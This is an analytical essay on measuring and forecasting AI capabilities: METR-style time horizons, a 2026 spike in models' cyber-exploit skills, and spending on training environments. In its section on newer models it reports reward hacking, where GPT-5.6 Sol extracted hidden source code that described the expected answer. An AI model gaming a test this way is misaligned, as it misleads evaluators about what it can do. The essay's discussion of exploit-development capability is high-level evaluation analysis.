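A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

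The human times also come from people who are new to the task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says that someone who already knew the project would usually be faster. A two-hour horizon therefore usually represents less than two hours of that person's work.

### Differences in level and in growth

Suppose the time horizon is 100 minutes in software and two minutes in computer use, and both double every four months. The gap is a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings, so computer use is about 23 months behind. The lag will stay the same while both keep doubling at that rate, and a forecaster who knows the trend can predict when computer use will reach any given level.

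If the computer-use time horizon starts doubling every two months, the forecast fails. A spike would therefore appear as faster growth in a domain or a jump above that domain's own trend, especially if other domains continued as before.

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are also more reliable than estimates of their length. If METR's human times were all double their true values, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

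### METR's comparison of domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks, using scores that others had published. For benchmarks with results for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard tasks, METR could fit the whole curve. For those with only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the original method. METR used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software.

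The data on how long tasks take people varied in quality. For OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through screen images, METR used the length of demonstrations and adjusted for people's 72% completion rate. For the AIME, it estimated how contestants should divide 180 minutes among 15 questions. For MATH, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on some of the problems.

| Domain | Benchmark | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
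|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI research | METR's own tasks | about 100 minutes | about 4 months |
| Contest mathematics | Mock AIME | 50 to 200 minutes or more | about 3 months |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar to software |
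| Self-driving | Tesla data | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Video questions | Video-MME, CG-Bench | not meaningful | not meaningful |

Computer use was about two years behind software but improving about as fast. According to METR, OSWorld traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. If clicking alone was holding the models back, improving it could have raised the horizon quickly. That spike would have come in the expected order, because clicking would have improved before computer use as a whole. METR doubts that clicking also explains the low scores on WebArena, where models could read a page's structure as text.

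Computer use has advanced a lot since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol by about seven points on OSWorld 2.0 and took about half as long per task. Those times are how long the models worked, so they can't be converted into a time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take humans.

METR warns that the individual results are noisy. It also notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore includes hardly any domains where such training would be difficult.

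### The software series

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the software test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows four of those estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
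| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, which made growth look faster. A modest change in a growth rate can therefore come from the choice of tasks.

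The intervals are wide because long tasks are scarce. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. Small changes in the analysis also affect longer horizon estimates more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

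One of the original paper's main authors replied to critics on METR's website in January 2026, agreeing that people overstate the precision of the horizons. The author could not say whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. But the paper's main purpose was to estimate the long-run growth rate, which such errors hardly affect because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. The author conceded that systematic errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

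A November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports much of this defense. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

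The same multiple may also represent different amounts of progress at different horizons. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was for 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to five hours. This may account for part of the rapid growth since 2024. GPT-4o, released that year, had a horizon of about six minutes, so more than two of the nearly six doublings between it and Opus 4.5 were below 30 minutes.

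### Newer models and longer tasks

By May 2026, METR was warning that its test could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The next month, METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such attempts as successes would make reward hacking look like progress on long tasks.

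METR released a new version, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially while models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

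This fits the idea that models improve most where a machine can check their work. But it is again a difference in level, and one round of tests can't show whether judgment is improving more slowly or started further behind.

### Horizons in computer security

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies METR's method to tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws in a small system. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling about every eight months.

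*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 AISI's estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, based on the 80% horizon for models since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two models tested later that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were substantially above even this trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of faster growth.

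AISI also could not measure the size of the break. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When a model never fails, the data don't show at what task length its success rate would drop, so the upper end of its estimated horizon is mostly guesswork.

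Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, also found rapid growth when it tested models against ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of just over three hours with two million tokens per task. Jack Clark's *Import AI 452* notes that both were above the fitted trends, so some of the acceleration had begun before Mythos Preview.

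These studies agree much less on how long the horizons are. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, a rough research note from July 2025, used five public benchmarks and found a horizon of six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. AISI's figure for about the same date was at least ten times as long. A threshold such as "a horizon of one hour" therefore means little without a specified set of tasks.

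The token limit matters almost as much. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens on the tasks it had failed, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens, because Lyptus reran only the failures. AISI keeps its limit low so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

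### Whether heavily trained fields grew faster

METR's comparison offers little support for the idea that reinforcement learning speeds up progress in the fields it targets. If it did, those fields should have shorter doubling times than others. Mathematics, one of the first targets, had a doubling time of about three months, near the fast end of the range. But computer use, which had much shorter time horizons, grew about as fast as software. The early targets mostly had longer time horizons. Self-driving grew much more slowly, but it involves a different kind of system, so the difference is weak evidence about language model training.

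Time horizons in each field began growing faster around the time reinforcement learning spread. In software, the doubling time since 2024 is less than half the doubling time since 2019, and in Lyptus's security series it is a little over half. The post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the speedup in software to the growing use of reinforcement learning, and predicts that the speedup will fade in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

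Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was more cautious. He had thought that scaling up this training might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Instead, the horizon's doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days, without any very large jumps.

The timing fits reinforcement learning as a cause, but pretraining, computing budgets and agent software were also changing. To separate their effects, researchers would need time horizons from before and after 2024 in a field that developers had not targeted. Neither METR's comparison nor the security studies provide these measurements.

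The closest substitute is data on messy work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's tasks with METR-style horizons for the same models, which Naam extrapolated from Epoch's index. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. This is the best evidence here that horizons grow more slowly on work that is hard to check, but it covers only a few months. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible requests. If a quarter of the tasks can't be done as described, no model can reach 80% at any length.

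Before spring 2026, time horizons were not growing faster in security than in software. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024, compared with 4.7 months for its own security tasks, both at 80% reliability. Adding Mythos Preview shortened the software doubling time only to four months. This might suggest that the model's jump was larger in security, although both tests were close to their limits and METR's software tasks include security exercises. The horizons therefore show a probable spike in security, but they don't establish that software improved less or what caused the spike.

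### The order of tasks within a horizon

The method assumes that longer tasks are harder for models, so it is poorly suited to detecting out-of-order spikes. Suppose a second model reverses the earlier example and passes 23% of the 15-minute tasks and 77% of the four-hour tasks. With equal numbers of each, both models score 50% overall. METR's shortcut for benchmarks that report only an overall score would give both models a horizon of one hour.

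*How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism of the main software series. It reproduced the trend from overall accuracy alone, without checking which tasks each model had solved. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that models find longer tasks harder fairly consistently, so one number is a reasonable summary. That is true of METR's software tasks on average, but less so in other fields. Video length barely predicts whether a model can answer a question about the video, and METR excluded benchmarks where the link between length and difficulty was too weak. Excluding them is sensible for estimating horizons, but it removes the fields where a model's order of difficulty differs most from the human one.

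The same critic observed that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range where most progress occurred in 2025. Many were security contests or machine learning exercises with publicly available descriptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of the six lasting two to four, most of which were security contests. The critic suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on security. If so, a developer could raise its software horizon by training on security alone, and the chart would make the gain look like general progress.

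METR's author ranked the limited number and range of tasks among the metric's biggest problems. The January reply adds that developers can turn any task a machine can grade into a training environment, so it is hard to build a gradable test that doesn't overestimate real-world performance. If a model's time horizon rises after such training, the gain may reflect practice on similar tasks. Only separate results for each kind of task would show which component skills had also improved.

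## Released models with and without cyber training

Computer security is the closest real case of a capability spike in a dangerous field. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which turned software flaws into working attacks far more often than its predecessors. Anthropic attributes this skill to general progress, but some outsiders suspect the company trained the model specifically for it.

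Two later models help test these explanations. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on security tasks, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed security material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both models still became much better at attacking software. So general training in coding and agent work can probably produce a large spike in cyber capability, although Opus 5 trailed at the hardest step. The easier skills came first, as evaluators assume, but the harder ones followed soon after, which left evaluators little warning.

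### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker needs two skills. The first, vulnerability discovery, is finding a flaw in a program. The second, exploit development, is turning a known flaw into an exploit, a working attack that makes the program do something its owner did not allow. Many flaws can crash a program but are hard to use for anything more.

Mythos Preview's improvement was clearest in exploit development. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, almost never succeeded at it. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147 but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The test left out some of Firefox's defenses, and the browser's developers had already fixed the flaws.

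*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in widely used software. With two hours per flaw and the usual defenses switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws in the intended way, while Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

The models were closer on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description. Anthropic reports scores of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6.

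### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 security benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind Epoch's general index. It compares the newest models' scores with the linear trend that earlier models had followed since early 2025.

| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 3 to 13 |
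| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

If the earlier trend had continued, a model with Mythos Preview's score would have arrived about seven months later. The two models' intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

Both models were also above the trend in time horizons, but those tests were too easy to measure the size of the jump. Epoch's index includes newer tests that leave more room for improvement, such as ExploitBench, which divides an exploit into 16 steps. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview completed 9.90 steps on average and GPT-5.5 completed 4.44. The two models had looked about equal on several older tests, partly because both were close to the maximum score. Some early comparisons had also used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5.

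Much of the jump in Epoch's index comes from four of its 15 benchmarks: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, a set of simulated networks, and a set of programs that manage cryptocurrency. Most of the 15 measure exploit development, so the index provides little evidence about discovery.

Mythos Preview was also ahead of the trend in general ability. On Anthropic's general index, it scored about 5.8 points above the trend, which rises 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead. Its cyber skills were clearly ahead of their own trend, but perhaps only two months further ahead than its general ability. The indexes use different tests and both estimates are imprecise, so the true difference could be much larger or close to zero.

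AISI, which tested the model independently, also called it a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks.

### How much discovery improved

Epoch AI is less certain that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just started Project Glasswing, which gave organizations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to search their own software for flaws. More searching would have found more flaws even without a better model.

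Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The successful run cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand that together cost almost $20,000. To show that Mythos Preview was better than an older model at finding such flaws, researchers would have to give the older model the same thousand runs.

Earlier tools were already good at discovery in at least one case. Mythos Preview examined the code of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, after other AI tools had checked it. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

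One of Anthropic's tests is a fairer comparison of the models. The company ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 caused 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest level and about 100 at the next. Mythos Preview caused 595 at those two levels combined, more than twice as many. So discovery improved, but much less than exploit development.

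### The dispute over the cause

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and argue that the same improvements help a model both repair flaws and exploit them. This is plausible because developing an exploit involves reading code, writing a program, running it and working out why it failed, all of which a model practices in ordinary software tasks.

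Some outside observers think Anthropic probably used reinforcement learning on security tasks. They point out that exploit development suits RLVR almost perfectly, because there is plenty of open-source software to practice on and a machine can check whether an attack worked. Developers had already built the necessary environments for software engineering, and a model that codes well will succeed at some attacks, which gives the training something to reinforce. Anthropic's safety staff had also built security tests that the company could have turned into training tasks. Finally, Mythos Preview improved much more in security than in most other areas, and earlier spikes in mathematics and coding had followed targeted training.

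Carlini and colleagues offer some support for the point about checking. Standard tools separate real memory errors from imagined ones, and all 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox's developers were real. But a skill could be easy to train without anyone having trained it, and these observers have no inside information. OpenAI also tried and failed to make gpt-oss dangerous, which suggests that a few hundred security exercises would not be enough.

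Anthropic's statement, like OpenAI's description of its mathematics model as general-purpose, may have a narrower meaning. The company may have scaled up a standard mixture of tasks that already included some security exercises. Another suggestion is that models get accidental practice at breaking software when they look for loopholes in their training tasks.

If general progress is enough, a model that matches Mythos overall should match it at exploit development without any security training. Opus 5 is close to a test of this.

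### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, a month after Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and that its cyber skills probably come from general improvements. The card also reports that Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead on some.

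The table compares the two models with Claude Opus 4.8, which Opus 5 replaced. The last column shows the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: any crash | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97% |
| Open-source programs: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox: at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
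| Firefox: working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench: average steps, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: attacks with several stages | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Anthropic's two system cards give different values for one of these figures, the share of open-source programs on which Opus 4.8 scored. The Opus 5 card reports 38.5%, and the Mythos 5 card reports 61.5%. The two add up to exactly 100%, so 38.5% is probably the share on which Opus 4.8 found nothing.

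Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws and at the early stages of an attack, but fell further behind on complete attacks. The Firefox test shows this most clearly because it measures partial and complete success on the same 250 attempts. Opus 4.8 turned 22 of its 172 partial successes into working exploits, or 13%. Opus 5 turned 131 of 218 into working exploits, or 60%, and Mythos 5 turned 221 of 225, or 98%.

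The near tie at finding flaws could partly reflect a limit of the test. Mythos Preview scored 76.7% on the same open-source programs, so the three strongest models all scored around 80%. If few of the remaining programs have flaws that any current model could find, the scores would not show how much the models differ.

These results partly support both explanations. Without deliberate security training, Opus 5 succeeded on the Firefox test almost six times as often as Opus 4.8, which favors Anthropic's view that general progress can produce the skill. But if only general ability mattered, Opus 5 should have come closer to Mythos 5 on complete exploits. Mythos 5 must have had some further advantage, which could be security training, larger size or different pretraining data.

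The advantage seems to be specific to writing exploits. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks, whose weaknesses include outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. It took over one network in eight of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in six. On a better-defended network that no model has fully taken over, Opus 5 got one step further than any other model but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models.

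Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have its cyber abilities. The comparison would be cleaner if it had said that it trained the Mythos models on security tasks. Its statement about Opus 5 is a little stronger because it rules out deliberate training on a kind of task, not just an intention to build a skill. Neither statement rules out a few security exercises in a large collection of coding tasks.

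### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's comparison has the advantage of using only versions of the same underlying model. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of domains.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as Moonshot scaled up this training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. A developer can therefore build a dangerous skill without intending to, even though some of its training tasks exercise that skill. The same may be true of Anthropic.

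Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with defenses switched on. The model had three attempts at each task and had to run its own code on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the score for K3.

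| Version | Tasks solved | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | −0.69 |
| K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% | 1.45 |
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 2.25 |

The score rose by 57.2 percentage points over K3 with the security data and by 47.7 points without it, so about 83% of the gain remained. Percentage points can understate a difference near the top of a scale, where few tasks are left to solve. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Log-odds, the scale behind the time-horizon curves, account for this. On that scale the gains are 2.94 and 2.14, so about 73% remained.

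Both estimates are rough because the test seems to be very small. Scores of 7, 17 and 19 out of 21 tasks would give exactly the three percentages in the table, and the 85.7% that Constantin reports for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is 18 out of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, removing the security data lowered the model's score by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. Anywhere from about half to all of the gain could then have survived. The released model's ten-task lead over K3 is much harder to attribute to chance.

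Most of the improvement therefore probably did not depend on the material that Moonshot removed. It may have come from practice at coding and long agent tasks, or from training that brought out security knowledge K3 already had. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology out of pretraining data, their models had almost none of that knowledge. But Moonshot removed material only from later stages, after K3 had learned from a broad collection of text.

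K3 had been weak at security for a model of its general ability. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% in a test by the British and American governments, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have seen few exploits in training. An American official had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced attack requests, so those outputs would contain plenty of coding but few exploits. Yet K3.1 Pro improved greatly without the security data, so a lack of examples was probably not the main reason K3 was weak.

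An independent test also found that the released model was strong. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Some people who suspected targeted training had predicted that open models would probably match Mythos Preview within a year by training on attacks in the same way. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a similar level on these networks sooner, but without the security data that such training would have used.

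### Other differences between the models

Neither comparison isolates the effect of security training. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 is larger than Opus 5, its size alone might explain why it finishes more exploits. Anthropic also trained Opus 5 partly on data that other models had generated. If one of those models had practiced on security tasks, Opus 5 could have learned some of its skill from that model's worked examples.

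Moonshot's comparison avoids the problem of model size, but K3.1 Pro had much more post-training than K3 across hundreds of domains. The results don't show which of those domains helped with exploits. Moonshot also removed the security text and the security tasks together, so the scores don't show how much of the lost gain came from reinforcement learning.

The models' developers ran most of the tests themselves. Moonshot's exploit test is internal. Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, although the benchmark's developers verified the results in the Mythos Preview comparison. In Anthropic's ExploitGym results for Opus 5, each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw. AISI's tests are independent, but they cover attacks on networks and used early versions of Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

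The Firefox results also depend on very few flaws. Anthropic found that almost every success by Mythos Preview relied on the same two, whichever crash it started from, so the 250 attempts amount to far fewer than 250 independent tests. A model that learned to exploit one of those flaws reliably could raise its score by dozens of percentage points. When Anthropic removed both flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Across the two versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one.

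### Whether the easier skills came first

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) provides the best evidence on the order of skills. It uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. Its 16 steps fall into five tiers. A model first reaches the faulty code and triggers the flaw. It then gains access to memory inside a protected area, extends that access beyond the area, and finally runs its own code.

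Cheng and colleagues found that all the models they tested could reach or trigger the flaws. Only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress toward memory access inside the protected area. Mythos Preview was the only one that could reliably get beyond that area. It did so for more than half of the 41 flaws and ran its own code for 21 of them. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) likewise notes that several public models reach the middle tier but struggle to go higher.

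The scoring hides some of the orders in which models might master the steps. According to Epoch AI, a model that runs its own code gets credit for all 16 steps, so one that skipped the middle steps would appear to have mastered them. But the scoring can't explain why earlier models completed the lower steps without reaching the top one, so the evidence that easier steps came first is sound.

Other tests show the same order. In the test on 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 caused many minor crashes but only one at the third of the five levels. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many minor crashes and reached the highest level on ten programs. On the Firefox test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have recognized the two most promising flaws but could not exploit them, so the ability to judge which flaws are worth pursuing came before the ability to exploit them.

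Smaller gains at each step could explain the large jump in complete exploits. The real number of steps is unknown, but if a Firefox exploit took five independent steps, Opus 4.8's success rate of 8.8% would require each step to work 62% of the time, compared with 88% for Opus 5 and 98% for Mythos 5.

An evaluator who tracked only one easier skill could still have mistaken this for an out-of-order spike. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the score on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce flaws, rose by 16 points, while the success rate on Firefox exploits rose from about 1% to more than 70%. CyberGym was a poor warning sign by then because models were already good at reproducing flaws, and Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated. A test of the steps between reproducing a flaw and exploiting it would have been more useful.

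Even the right tests gave little warning. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and it announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. By mid-2026, Mythos 5 scored 47% on the nine CyScenarioBench challenges that Anthropic used. The unfinished version of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5, which suggests that the skill passed through an intermediate level during development. Anthropic could have tested for that level before the final model existed, but most outside evaluators could not.

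The order is least clear for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its score on Moonshot's test of long coding projects rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, while its score on the exploit test rose from 33.3% to 81%. Both tasks require a model to plan, test and correct its work over many steps, which is a reason to expect the scores to rise together, but a coding score is a crude measure of the skills an exploit needs. A given improvement may also raise the score on one of Moonshot's tests much more than on the other. Since Moonshot has published the weights of both models, outside researchers could run them on ExploitBench and see whether the lower steps improved as much as the complete exploits.

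## Spending on training environments as an advance sign

Outside evaluators had little warning of the jump in models' cyber skills in spring 2026. They might have had more warning if they had known what developers were training on. Somebody has to build training tasks before a model can practice on them, so spending on RL environments could in principle show where the next spike will come.

Spending on training environments has so far been a poor advance sign of capability spikes. Outsiders learned of most of the spending after scores had risen, and the published totals rarely separate one domain from another. The tasks are also so cheap that a developer could train heavily for a dangerous domain without visibly changing its total spending.

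### Who builds environments, and at what price

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who worked at environment startups, leading AI companies and smaller, newer AI companies. Older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge now sell environments too, and the main advantage of these suppliers is that they can put many people on a project quickly. AI companies also have their own teams building environments, and makers of business software probably help build environments around their products.

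In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 startups that sell training environments. Almost all were at an early stage, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen of them and is often a new company's first customer. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, separate research teams buy what they need, mainly for coding and computer use.

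The two articles, both from January 2026, give these typical prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract | hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars per quarter |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

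Most tasks cost less than the computing needed to train on them, which the training-environment company Mechanize estimates at about $2,400 per task. If each task cost $200 to $2,000, the 264 security challenges that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss would have cost $53,000 to $528,000 in total. A set of 10,000 would cost $2 million to $20 million, or more if the tasks needed elaborate simulated networks.

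### Environment budgets and compute budgets

The largest reported figure comes from The Information, which wrote in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. It is not publicly known whether the company did so. If it did, 10,000 security tasks would have made up at most 2% of the total.

Computing costs far more than environments. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. An environment budget of $1 billion a year, or $750 million over nine months, would be 17% of the 2025 figure and 4% of the 2026 figure. To keep pace with computing, that budget would have had to grow to more than $4 billion a year. Sacra's figures include the cost of serving customers, so environments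 would be a larger share of the training budget alone.

OpenAI's budget is larger still. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the company planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Barber and Denain cite a projection that about $19 billion of this would go to research and development.

Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public have made more of its finances visible. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the securities filing, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. R&D World reports that the company spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. Neither figure shows how much it spent on training environments, either in total or for a particular domain.

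### What suppliers earn

The suppliers' revenue is more informative, though most of the figures come from the suppliers themselves. They usually report annualized revenue, which scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year.

| Company | What it sells | Annualized revenue | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Expert work, grading and environments | about $3 billion | October 2026 |
| Snorkel AI | Datasets and environments | over $350 million | September 2026 |
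| Ooak | Corporate data and simulated offices | over $100 million | December 2026 |
| Halluminate | Finance environments | tens of millions of dollars | October 2026 |

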